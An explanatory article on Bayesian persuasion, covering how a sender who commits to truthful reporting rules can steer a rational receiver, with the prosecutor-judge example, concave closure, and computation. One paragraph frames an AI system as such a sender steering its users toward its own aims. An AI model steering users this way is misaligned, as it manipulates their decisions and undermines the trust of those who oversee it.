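# Bayesian persuasion: how a sender bound to truthful reports can still steer a rational receiver

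## How can a truthful report, designed in advance, steer a rational listener?

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economics and game theory of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, just by choosing what information will be revealed. The sender picks a procedure for producing and reporting information, shows it to the receiver, and must then report the result exactly as it comes out. The receiver sees the result and makes the decision. The receiver is fully rational, understands the procedure, and knows that the sender picked it out of self-interest. The sender can still change how often the receiver does what the sender wants, sometimes greatly.

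Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) introduced the name and the general theory. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. "Persuasion" here means influencing the receiver only by changing her beliefs, without paying her, threatening her, or altering what she stands to gain from her choices. The paper's opening example, about a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts, illustrates most of the theory.

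### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge, the receiver, does not know whether a defendant is guilty or innocent. This fact, which matters to her decision, is called the state. Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor agree that the probability of guilt is 0.3, which is called the prior. Her revised probability after seeing some evidence is called the posterior.

The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whatever the truth. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. If she puts the probability of guilt at μ, her expected payoff is μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting, so she convicts whenever μ is at least 0.5. This threshold is the lowest posterior at which the receiver takes the action the sender wants. The prior is 0.3, so she acquits if she learns nothing more.

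The prosecutor controls only the investigation, which for Kamenica and Gentzkow includes choices such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The model represents these choices as a reporting rule, which gives the probability of each possible report in each state. Two reports are enough here, "g" and "i", so a rule consists of two numbers, the probability of g if the defendant is guilty and the probability of g if the defendant is innocent. A laboratory test that never misses a guilty person but comes back positive for one innocent person in ten is the rule (1, 0.1). Economists also call a reporting rule a signal, experiment, information structure or signalling scheme.

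Events run in this order:

1. The prosecutor chooses a reporting rule, knowing no more about the defendant than the judge does.
2. The judge sees which rule the prosecutor has chosen.
3. Chance draws the state, guilty with probability 0.3 and innocent with probability 0.7.
4. The investigation runs and a report appears, g or i, with the probabilities that the rule assigns to that state.
5. The judge sees the report and moves from her prior to a posterior by Bayes's rule.
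6. She convicts if the posterior is 0.5 or more, and otherwise acquits.

A real defendant is guilty or innocent long before anyone orders a test, but the model requires only that the prosecutor cannot tailor the rule to whether this defendant is guilty, that the judge knows the rule, and that the outcome reaches her as the rule specifies. Economists call this combination commitment, and everything below depends on it.

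### A hundred defendants

Bayes's rule is easiest to follow with counts. Picture 100 defendants who all look alike to the court, 30 of them guilty and 70 innocent, and suppose that the prosecutor applies the same rule to every one. When a report g arrives, the judge asks what fraction of the defendants who yield g are guilty. That fraction is her posterior. In symbols,

Pr(guilty | g) = 0.3 × Pr(g | guilty) / [0.3 × Pr(g | guilty) + 0.7 × Pr(g | innocent)].

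An investigation that returns g for every defendant produces no information. The g pile holds all 100 people, 30 of them guilty, so the posterior is 0.3, the same as the prior, and the judge acquits everybody. Dughmi and Xu point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) that a prosecutor who announces "guilty" in every case gets the same result, because a judge who knows of the policy attaches no meaning to the word.

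Full disclosure is a rule that reveals the state exactly. The report is g for the 30 guilty defendants and i for the 70 innocent ones, so the judge convicts 30% of the time and is certain of guilt in each conviction.

Full disclosure raises the judge's belief that a guilty defendant is guilty to 1, but she would convict at 0.5. The prosecutor can therefore order a less discriminating investigation, one that also yields g for some innocent defendants. If it yields g for 10 of the 70 innocent defendants, 40 people get that result, 30 of them guilty. The posterior is 0.75, and the judge convicts all 40. With 20 innocent defendants in the group, the posterior is 0.6 and she convicts all 50. With 30, exactly half of the 60 are guilty, and she still convicts them all. With 31, just over 49% are guilty, and she acquits all 61.

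The prosecutor therefore stops at 30 of the 70 innocent people. Under the optimal rule, a guilty defendant always yields g, while an innocent one yields g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. The judge convicts 60% of all defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as pooling innocent defendants with guilty ones, while keeping the share of guilty defendants in the group high enough for the judge to convict.

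From here on, "steering" means choosing a rule so that the receiver takes the sender's preferred action more often. The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The prosecutor raises the conviction rate by 60 percentage points compared with no information, and by 30 points compared with full disclosure. The second comparison is more informative, because half of the 60 points would have come from the judge learning the truth.

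The prosecutor cannot win more convictions by changing how often guilty or innocent defendants yield g. If 5 of the 30 guilty defendants yielded i, report g would cover 25 guilty defendants and could cover at most 25 innocent ones before the judge stopped convicting, for a total of 50 convictions instead of 60. Each guilty defendant who yields i loses the prosecutor two convictions, that defendant's own and that of an innocent defendant, so the guilty should yield g with probability 1. For the innocent, a probability below 3/7 produces fewer convictions than the judge would allow, and one above 3/7 lowers the judge's posterior after g below 0.5, so the judge convicts no one.

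Adding more kinds of report, such as strong, weak or inconclusive evidence, would not help either. Whatever the reports are, the judge convicts only on those for which at least half of the defendants are guilty. So at least half of all the people she convicts are guilty, and since only 30 people are guilty, no rule can lead her to convict more than 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow use a similar argument to simplify the general problem. The sender can merge all the reports that lead the receiver to the same action without changing what she does, so the sender needs no more reports than there are actions. In their working paper, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) therefore interpret g as a recommendation to convict and i as a recommendation to acquit.

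The 60% figure assumes that the judge convicts when her posterior is exactly 0.5, where she is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow adopt this as a convention, and the result barely depends on it. If innocent defendants yield g with probability 0.42 instead of 3/7 (about 0.429), the posterior after g is about 0.505, so the judge strictly prefers to convict, and she does so 59.4% of the time. Dughmi and Xu avoid the tie in this way. In their version, the prior is 1/3 and the prosecutor claims guilt "just under half the time" when the defendant is innocent.

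### Why the judge goes along

A sensible judge has no reason to discount the evidence further because of the prosecutor's motives. She knows the rule that generates the reports, so she knows that 30 of the 60 defendants who yield g are guilty. The 60 already include every innocent defendant who yields g because of the investigation the prosecutor chose. If she discounted the evidence any further, she would put the probability of guilt below its correct value of one half.

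The prosecutor's motive explains why the judge is looking at this rule rather than another. She learns nothing about the defendant from it, because the prosecutor had no private information about the defendant when choosing the rule. In *A Theory of Influence*, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) distinguish withholding information from choosing not to gather it. I can draw conclusions from your silence if I know you are withholding something, but not if I know you decided not to look, since you are then as ignorant as I am.

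Nor does the judge end up with false beliefs. When she thinks guilt has probability 0.5, half of the defendants in that position are guilty, and when she is certain of innocence she is right. (Her verdicts are correct in 70 cases out of 100, exactly as many as if she had acquitted everyone unheard.)

The prosecutor exploits the fact that a verdict is all-or-nothing. Bayes's rule requires the average of the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement Bayes plausibility, and they show that rationality imposes no other restriction on the posteriors a sender can bring about. The optimal rule meets the requirement, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It lowers the judge's belief to zero for 40 defendants, which loses no convictions because she would have acquitted them at 0.3 anyway. This allows her belief about the other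 60 to rise to 0.5, which is just enough to convict. If the judge instead set sentences in proportion to her belief, the average sentence would be the same under every rule, and the prosecutor would have nothing to gain.

The sender should therefore design the report so that bad news is as discouraging as possible and good news is just favorable enough to persuade the receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow see the same pattern in a car salesman who tells some customers that a model is not for them. This makes him more credible to the remaining customers, ideally just enough that they buy.

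### Any prior, any threshold

The counting argument works for any prior p and any threshold t, as long as p is below t. (If p is already at or above t, the receiver takes the preferred action by default, and the sender does best to produce no information at all.)

Let x be the share of cases in which the receiver takes the sender's preferred action. In every such case her posterior is at least t, and in the remaining cases it is at least 0. Since the posteriors average to p, it follows that p ≥ x × t, and so

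x ≤ p/t.

The sender can reach this bound. Let the favourable state always produce the favourable report, and let the unfavourable state produce it with probability q, chosen so that the posterior lands exactly on t:

p / [p + (1 − p)q] = t, which gives q = p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)].

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, q is 3/7. The favourable report then appears with probability p + (1 − p)q = p/t. Under full disclosure the receiver would take the action with probability p, so the sender's rule multiplies that probability by 1/t, whatever the prior.

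With the prior held at 0.3, the threshold makes an enormous difference:

| Threshold t | Chance that an innocent defendant yields g | Convictions under the optimal rule (p/t) | Convictions under full disclosure (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 33.3% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 30.3% | 30% |

So the 60% conviction rate depends a good deal on the judge's willingness to convict on even odds, which no criminal court professes to do. If she insists on 90% certainty, choosing the investigation lets the prosecutor raise the conviction rate only 3.3 percentage points above what full disclosure would produce. At 99%, the gain is 0.3 points. The rate is still far above the 0% she would convict with no information, but full disclosure would achieve nearly all of that increase.

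The formula's implications are more worrying when the threshold for acting is low, as it is for many decisions where acting has little downside or failing to act is dangerous. In an invented example, 5% of patients have a disease, and a doctor orders a scan once the chance of disease reaches 10%. If the company that sells the scans could design the preliminary test, it could have half of all patients scanned, even though the doctor is perfectly rational and every test result is reported to her truthfully. Full disclosure would send only 5% for scans.

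The sender can also gain a lot when the prior is just below the threshold. At p = 0.49 and t = 0.5, the judge never convicts without information, convicts 49% of the time under full disclosure, and convicts 98% of the time under the prosecutor's optimal rule.

### What "truthful" covers

Truthfulness in this model requires only that the prosecutor neither falsify nor hide the outcome of an investigation once it has been produced. In the words of the 2009 working paper, the sender must tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Kamenica and Gentzkow find a legal counterpart in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions would willingly disclose the incriminating evidence, so the judge sees everything.

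All of that concerns what happens after the investigation, and the prosecutor still chooses which investigation to run. In the working paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow distinguish two commitments a sender can make, to disclose whatever it learns and to stay partly uninformed. The oath ensures disclosure but has no bearing on the ignorance. In the example, the prosecutor never ordered a test that would separate the 30 guilty people in the g pile from the 30 innocent ones, so nobody has suppressed its result.

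Report g is truthful in the sense that the investigation did come out as g, and the judge uses the rule to work out how likely guilt is given that result. Half of the defendants who yield g are innocent, so the report would be false half the time if it meant "this defendant is guilty".

This matters more when the sender already knows the state, which the model also allows. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that adopt coarse grading policies. Suppose a school has 30 strong students and 70 weak ones, and employers will hire anyone who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. If the school publishes a policy of passing every strong student and three in seven of the weak ones, employers will hire all 60 who pass. The school knows which of them are weak, but it has been truthful in the model's sense because it graded as it said it would. This is formally the same as the prosecutor's problem,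 though many people would find it much less honest.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can choose any rule for the investigation, including one that implicates innocent people exactly three times in seven. Brocas and Carrillo had already worked out a natural way to arrive at this rule with ordinary evidence. In their model, a "leader" collects small pieces of evidence one at a time. Each piece points to the true state with some probability above one half, is free to collect, and becomes public at once, so the leader never knows more than the decision-maker. The leader can influence the decision only by choosing when to stop collecting evidence.

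A leader who mainly wants one particular action stops the flow of evidence as soon as the shared belief reaches the threshold for that action. Until then he lets it continue, unless the opposite state becomes almost certain. The belief moves up and down as evidence arrives, but its expected future value always equals its present value. Brocas and Carrillo show that a belief starting at p reaches an upper level H before a lower level L with probability (p − L)/(H − L). If L is 0 and H is the threshold t, this probability is p/t. By their formula, when the state is unfavourable, the decision-maker still takes the leader's preferred action with probability p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t. This is again 3/7 for the prosecutor's numbers, and 1/2 for even odds and a threshold of 2/3.

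More informative evidence brings the belief to one end or the other sooner, but it doesn't change the probability of reaching each end. (This ignores a small overshoot, since Brocas and Carrillo treat the running tally of evidence as continuous.) So the prosecutor can do without a specially miscalibrated test by ordering honest tests one after another, disclosing every result, and stopping at the right moment.

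Their examples include a committee chair who decides when to end discussion and call the vote. *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release from the University of Southern California, where both economists worked, applies the idea to a drug company that must publish the findings of all its studies. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company can decline to run the follow-up. "It's not necessary to have extra information," Brocas explained.

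This all assumes that the sender controls the supply of evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede in a footnote that if an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady* requires the prosecutor to report what the witness knows, even if it spoils the prosecutor's plan. A duty to disclose therefore matters more when facts can turn up that the sender did not look for.

Commitment of this kind sets the model apart from older economic work on communication. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982, the sender can say anything without penalty. In verifiable disclosure, which goes back to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, the sender may withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Senders in these models typically know the state, and the receiver has to guess what they are holding back. The prosecutor's judge doesn't have to guess, and the prosecutor gains at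 least as much as he could in any of those other games. Being bound to the truth helps the prosecutor because a report that he could tamper with would sway the judge less.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than the courtroom story and was first used in arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote reports on gradual disarmament under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In gradual disarmament, neither side knows exactly what an agreement is worth because it is unsure of the other's arsenal. The reports were famous but almost impossible to get hold of until they appeared as a book, Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). The French game theorist Sylvain Sorin, reviewing the book in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls his frustration at not finding them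 in 1978, until a colleague gave him copies.

In the simplest of their models, chance picks one of several games, only one player learns which, and the two then play it repeatedly, each seeing the other's moves. An informed player who exploits what he knows reveals it through his moves, but the knowledge is useless to him if he never exploits it. Often he does best to reveal part of it, by randomising his moves in a way that depends on what he knows. Such a player can lead his opponent to any set of posteriors that average to the prior. Sorin calls this result the "splitting lemma", and it is the original form of Bayes plausibility. The prize citation on the page *Michael B. Maschler* from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, credits the theory with setting out how much to reveal and conceal. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why their own problem has the same structure. When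 a game goes on for ever and only the long-run average payoff counts, the opening moves have no direct effect on that payoff and serve purely as reports, and the equilibrium concept implicitly lets the informed player commit to a way of making them.

Forty years later, economists rediscovered the idea from other directions. Brocas and Carrillo believed that nobody in economics had examined how people gain influence by controlling public information, as opposed to having private information. *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) contains the p/t result, but only for two states and one simple kind of evidence.

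In a 2009 draft of *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal start from an internet platform whose ads differ in their profit per click and their value to users. A user clicks if an ad's expected value exceeds a private cost, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of a click equals the expected value. Suppose two ads appear equally often. The first earns the platform 1 per click and is worth 0.2 to the user, while the second earns 0.2 and is worth 1. If the platform labels them accurately, users click on the first ad 20% of the time and on the second every time, so the platform earns an average of 0.2 per showing from each. If it gives both the same label, users click on each 60% of the time, and average earnings rise to 0.36 because the total number of clicks stays the same but more of them go to the more profitable ad.

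The published version, Rayo and Segal (2010), calls the useful ads "baits" and the lucrative ones "switches". Rayo and Segal also argue that reputation can hold such a sender to its rule when no law does. A platform that deals with a long succession of users would lose more in the long run by overstating the relevance of its ads than it would gain in the short run.

Kamenica and Gentzkow circulated their working paper in November 2009 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in October 2011. They cited all of this earlier work and did not claim the basic observation about posteriors as their own. They added general results that hold for any finite set of states and any preferences on either side. They also showed how to find the best a sender can do from a single curve, the concave closure, which Aumann and Maschler had used for their repeated games.

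People who oversee AI systems have reason to care about Bayesian persuasion, because an AI may know more than they do and have different aims. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models this situation, with the AI as the committed sender and the human user as the receiver. Ordinary engineering may itself create the commitment, since *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats fixing a language model's weights and deploying it as a commitment to a rule for how it will converse.

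## How much can the sender gain, and when is there nothing to gain?

Counting defendants is enough when there are two states, two actions and a sender who wants the same action whatever the truth. With more states or actions, or a sender who cares about the truth as well as the decision, counting soon becomes impractical. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem by searching through the beliefs that a reporting rule can leave the receiver with, rather than through the rules themselves. The best payoff can then be read off a graph.

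### Which posteriors can a sender produce?

Write ω for a state and μ₀(ω) for its prior probability. The receiver picks an action a, which gives her u(a, ω) and gives the sender v(a, ω). A reporting rule π assigns a probability π(r | ω) to each report r in each state. After seeing r, the receiver's posterior for ω is

μ_r(ω) = π(r | ω) μ₀(ω) / Pr(r),

where Pr(r) is the overall probability of the report. She then takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

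Bayes plausibility, the requirement that the posteriors average to the prior, follows from Bayes' rule. If we multiply both sides of the rule by Pr(r) and sum over all reports, the left side becomes the average posterior for ω. The right side becomes μ₀(ω) times the sum of π(r | ω) over the reports, and that sum is 1 because some report must appear.

It takes slightly more work to show that nothing else limits the sender. Suppose he wants the posteriors μ₁, μ₂ and so on to occur with probabilities τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and suppose that they average to the prior. Let him use the rule

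π(r | ω) = τ_r μ_r(ω) / μ₀(ω).

These numbers are never negative, and in each state they add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. Bayes's rule then gives the posterior μ_r with probability τ_r, as the sender wanted.

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and the prosecutor wants to leave the judge with a posterior of either 0.2 or 0.6. These average to the prior if 0.6 occurs a quarter of the time. By the formula, the incriminating report must then appear with probability 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1/2 for a guilty defendant and 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 1/7 for an innocent one. Out of 100 defendants, 15 guilty and 10 innocent people get the incriminating report, and 15 guilty and 60 innocent people get the other. Applying the same formula to the posteriors 0 and 0.5 gives the prosecutor's optimal rule.

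A sender can always merge reports that lead to the same action, as the prosecutor did, without changing what the receiver does. Her posterior after the merged report is a weighted average of the old posteriors. Each action's expected payoff is linear in her belief, so an action that is best at each of the old posteriors is also best at their average. The sender therefore needs at most one report for each action, which serves as a recommendation to take it.

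This argument works only if the receiver always takes her best action. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study a receiver who may take any action that is nearly best. They construct a case with only two actions and three states in which a sender who just recommends actions gets at most half of what richer reports would guarantee him.

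### Building the concave closure

Let S(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on the belief μ. For the prosecutor, S(μ) is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 when μ is at least 0.5.

If a rule leaves the judge sometimes at one belief and otherwise at another, a straight line joins the points on this graph at those two beliefs. The prosecutor's average payoff is the line's height at the prior. The line from (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 1) has height 0.25 at 0.3, which matches the judge's 25% conviction rate under the rule with those posteriors. Moving the left end to a belief of 0 raises the height to 0.5, and then moving the right end to 0.5 raises it to 0.6. Moving the right end further left would lower the line, because S is 0 below 0.5. No other line between two points on the graph is higher at 0.3.

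Doing this for every possible prior gives a new function, equal to 2μ for μ up to 0.5 and to 1 for μ above 0.5. This is the concave closure of S, the smallest concave function that lies on or above S. (A function is concave if a line segment joining two points of its graph never rises above the graph.) Its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the top of S. The same principle applies with three states, but the beliefs fill a triangle and the string becomes a sheet.

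The height of the closure at the prior is the commitment payoff, the most a sender can expect when he can commit to any rule. So the sender does better than by giving no information exactly when the closure lies above S at the prior, and his gain is the vertical distance between the two at that point.

Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that a sender who has committed to an optimal rule never wants to generate more information after seeing the report, whatever the report was. On the graph, the closure touches S at each posterior that an optimal rule produces, since otherwise the sender could have done better by splitting that posterior further. So even a prosecutor who gets a disappointing report has nothing to gain from another test.

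Suppose the judge now has a third option, so she can acquit, convict on a lesser charge, or convict on the full charge. She prefers the lesser conviction once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5 and the full one once it reaches 0.8. (These thresholds follow if her payoffs from the three verdicts are 1, 0.2 and −0.6 when the defendant is innocent, and 0, 0.8 and 1 when the defendant is guilty.) The prosecutor gets 0 for an acquittal, 1 for a full conviction, and an amount w between 0 and 1 for a lesser conviction.

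S now has two steps, with corners at (0.5, w) and (0.8, 1). The line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 1) has height 0.625 at 0.5. If w is larger than 0.625, the first corner lies above that line and the closure bends there. If w is smaller, the closure follows the line, and the prosecutor never aims for the lesser conviction.

| Worth of a lesser conviction (w) | Prior | Posteriors under the best rule | Payoff with no information | Payoff with full disclosure | Commitment payoff |
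|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

In the last row, a judge with no information would convict every defendant on the lesser charge. The prosecutor still prefers an investigation that clears a quarter of them completely, because the judge then convicts the other three quarters on the more serious charge.

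### When is there something to gain?

If S is concave, it equals its concave closure, so the sender can do no better than stay silent, whatever the prior. If S is convex, the highest line always runs between the extreme beliefs, so full disclosure is best. If S is a straight line, it is both concave and convex, and every rule gives the sender the same payoff, as with the judge who sets sentences in proportion to her belief.

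If the sender's payoff always equals the receiver's, S is convex because better information can only help her choose, so he tells her everything. If his payoff is instead always the negative of hers, S is concave and he tells her nothing.

Most problems with a finite list of actions give a jagged S that is neither concave nor convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer a test for these problems that doesn't require drawing anything. The test is whether there is any information the sender would share, meaning some belief μ such that, if he privately held it, he would rather have the receiver act on it than take her default action, the one she takes at the prior. If no such belief exists, he gains nothing from any rule. If one exists and the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, he can gain.

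The proof uses the receiver's strict preference for her default action, which lets her belief move slightly away from μ without changing that action. The sender designs a rule that usually moves her belief slightly away from μ and occasionally moves it all the way to μ. The prosecutor could, for instance, leave the judge at 0.29 most of the time and at 0.5 in about 4.8% of cases. He loses nothing at 0.29, because she was acquitting anyway, and he gains a conviction whenever she reaches 0.5. The argument still holds if the sender also cares about the state, because his expected payoff from any fixed action is linear in the belief. On average, he gets what the default action would have given him, plus a bonus whenever the belief reaches μ.

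A receiver with finitely many actions is exactly indifferent only at isolated beliefs when there are two states, and only along thin boundaries when there are more. So a sender who has information he would share almost always gains. But the gain can be very small. When one defendant in a thousand is guilty, the prosecutor gains convictions in only 0.2% of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain may also become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

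### Two marks of an optimal rule

When the graph has too many dimensions to draw, it helps to know what properties an optimal rule must have. In the prosecutor's case, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both properties hold in a much wider range of cases.

If an action is the sender's worst in every state, then under an optimal rule a receiver who takes it is certain that it is right for her. Otherwise, the report that led her to take it would also cover some states in which another action would be better for her. The sender could reveal those states separately, and she would then choose an action he prefers.

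A receiver can be certain which action is best for her without being certain of the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a firm that lets a consumer try its product, where the state is how well the product suits her. Under the trial that is best for the firm, a consumer who doesn't buy knows that the product suits her less than her alternative does, but she may not know how much less.

Everywhere else, the receiver is indifferent between two actions. At any posterior that leaves some doubt about every state, a strict preference would be a wasted margin, and the sender could use it up by mixing in some less favourable cases. In the second row of the table the judge is indifferent after both reports, once between acquittal and the lesser charge and once between the two charges. (The indifference property needs a technical assumption, which excludes senders who are themselves exactly indifferent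 between the relevant actions.)

If the receiver responds only to the expected value of the state, and the sender cares only about her response, we can simplify a problem with many states by drawing S against the expected state. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the closure of this graph correctly shows whether the sender can gain, but its height is only an upper bound on how much he gets. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver matches her action to its expected value, and the sender gets the square of her action. The closure at the prior mean of 0 has height 1. The sender's payoff is convex, so he does best to reveal everything, and that earns him only 2/3. He could get 1 only if the receiver's expected value were always −1 or 1, and truthful reports can't produce either value when the state is 0.

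### The lobbyist

We can solve the lobbyist example fully by hand, and the answer is quite different from the one in the courtroom example. A politician chooses a policy a between 0 and 1. The state ω, also between 0 and 1, is the policy that would be best for society, and her loss is (a − ω)². A lobbyist can commission a study of ω. His own ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy he favours, larger than 1, and α measures how much his ideal moves with ω. His loss is the squared distance between a and this ideal.

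The politician sets the policy equal to the expected value of ω, which I will call m. Expanding the lobbyist's square gives

S = (2α − 1)m² + 2(1 − α)²ω*m − α²E[ω²] − (1 − α)²ω*².

Only the (2α − 1)m² term has an average that depends on the study. Bayes plausibility requires the posteriors to average to the prior, which fixes the averages of m and E[ω²], and the last term is a constant. A more informative study spreads m out, which raises the average of m². So the lobbyist wants full disclosure if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below. At exactly 1/2, he is indifferent among all studies.

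The lobbyist's gain does not depend on his favoured policy ω*. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Full disclosure raises the average of m² from 0.25 to 0.5, so a lobbyist with α = 0.8 gains 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 from it, whether his favoured policy is 2 or 200. With α = 0.2 he would lose 0.15 in either case. A study can change how closely policy follows the facts but not the average policy, so his frustration about the average doesn't affect his gain.

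A partly revealing study is never strictly better for the lobbyist, yet industry-funded research is commonly observed to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where such studies benefit the lobbyist, the audience is probably not fully rational, or the lobbyist can distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs differ from those in the example. The last explanation seems to me the most ordinary. If the politician had to vote yes or no instead of adjusting the policy by degrees, S would have steps again, and the lobbyist could again have a reason to reveal only part of the truth.

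### Why closer preferences can mean less information

When a sender's and receiver's preferences move closer together, the sender may reveal more or less. The lobbyist reveals more as α rises. But if the judge moves toward the prosecutor and her threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the prosecutor's best rule implicates 43% of innocent defendants instead of 5%, so it gives her less information. If her threshold falls to 0.3, she convicts by default and he investigates nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe two opposing effects. A receiver who is easier to persuade needs less evidence, but a sender also benefits more from informing someone who will use the information as he would. The sender's payoff never falls when the receiver moves toward him as the judge does here.

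Suppose the prosecutor also cares about the judge's payoff and adds ρ times it to his own. Each wrongful conviction then adds 1 to his payoff because it is a conviction and subtracts ρ because it is unjust. He therefore keeps his original rule when ρ is below 1 and switches to full disclosure when ρ is above 1. In this example, caring more about the judge's payoff never makes him less informative, though it has no effect until ρ reaches 1.

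In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2022) work out how far this generalises when only the expected state matters, as it does in every two-state problem. If the sender adds a constant positive multiple of the receiver's payoff to his own, he never switches to a strictly less informative rule. To guarantee that his new rule is at least as informative as the old one, they need either two states or an extra condition on the shape of S. An S-shaped curve meets this condition, but many other curves don't.

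How the sender cares about the receiver also matters. Suppose he dislikes inequality in her fortunes, so he gives more weight to her expected payoff when it is low. Information makes her expected payoff vary more, because some reports are good news for her and others bad. Curello and Sinander show that a sender who comes to care about her in this way may give her strictly less information than before.

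### Computing the best rule

Drawing graphs is hopeless with dozens of states, but because the reports can be recommendations, a computer can treat the sender's problem as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the probabilities π(a | ω) of recommending action a in state ω:

maximise Σ_ω Σ_a μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω)

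subject to Σ_a π(a | ω) = 1 for every state ω,

Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and b,

and π(a | ω) ≥ 0.

The constraints in the third line, called obedience constraints, require that a receiver who is recommended action a does at least as well by following the recommendation as by taking any other action b. In the prosecutor example, let x and y be the probabilities of recommending conviction for a guilty and an innocent defendant. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y, and obedience to "convict" requires 0.3x ≥ 0.7y. The solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7, as before.

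Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* gives an example where the answer is harder to guess. An investor must choose one of two stocks. Each is independently of type L, M or H with equal probability, and these types have short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2 respectively. The investor cares only about short-term returns, while the adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for type M and 0 for the others. If the adviser reveals both types, the investor picks an H stock whenever there is one, and so ends up with an M stock one third of the time. The same is true if the adviser reveals nothing. The adviser's best rule is to recommend the M stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. The investor follows this advice because the recommended stock has a very slightly higher expected short-term return, and so ends up with an M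 stock whenever there is one, which is 5/9 of the time. Steering can therefore work better than silence or full disclosure even for a sender whose goals are more sensible than the receiver's.

The programme itself is easy to solve when someone can write it down. The trouble is its size. With two stocks of three types there are nine states, but with 20 there are about 3.5 billion. Dughmi and Xu find that the cost of a solution depends on how much structure the prior has:

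- If the actions' payoffs are independent and identically distributed, an algorithm can find the exact optimum in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and types. A much simpler rule, which reports on each action separately, guarantees the sender at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%, when payoffs are nonnegative.
- If the payoffs are independent but differently distributed, computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which no fast method is known.
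- If the prior is arbitrary and the algorithm can only draw samples from it, it can still get within any chosen margin ε of the optimum in polynomial time. The price is that the receiver may lose up to ε by obeying.

I don't think the hardness result protects receivers much. It concerns the exact optimum, and a sender who can draw samples will usually be satisfied with getting close to it, provided that the receiver accepts a tiny loss. His problem is harder if he can't predict which nearly best response she will choose. Yang and Zhang show that a sender who must guard against all such responses cannot in general compute his exact optimum in polynomial time unless P = NP, though he can if there are few states or few actions.

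The sender's problem can also be approached through its dual, a companion linear programme that reaches the same optimum from above. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) interprets the dual as a pricing problem. The states are raw materials, the prior is the sender's stock of them, and each posterior is a recipe that combines them into a payoff. A wholesaler wants to buy the entire stock as cheaply as possible, but must offer prices at which no recipe is worth more than the materials it uses. The least the wholesaler can pay equals the sender's commitment payoff.

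For the prosecutor, the right prices are 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. At these prices, a hundred defendants, thirty of them guilty, total 60, which is the number of convictions he can get. The graph also shows these prices. The closure at 0.3 lies on the line 2μ, which, when extended to both ends, is 0 at certain innocence and 2 at certain guilt.

A rule is optimal if the states can be given prices such that the sender's payoff at each posterior the rule produces equals the average price weighted by that posterior, and his payoff at any other posterior is no higher than the corresponding average. Dworczak and Kolotilin use this to show that full disclosure is optimal if and only if, at every belief μ, S(μ) is no higher than the average, weighted by μ, of the sender's payoffs when the receiver is certain of the state. The prosecutor fails this test at a belief of 0.5,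 where he gets 1 and the average is only 0.5.

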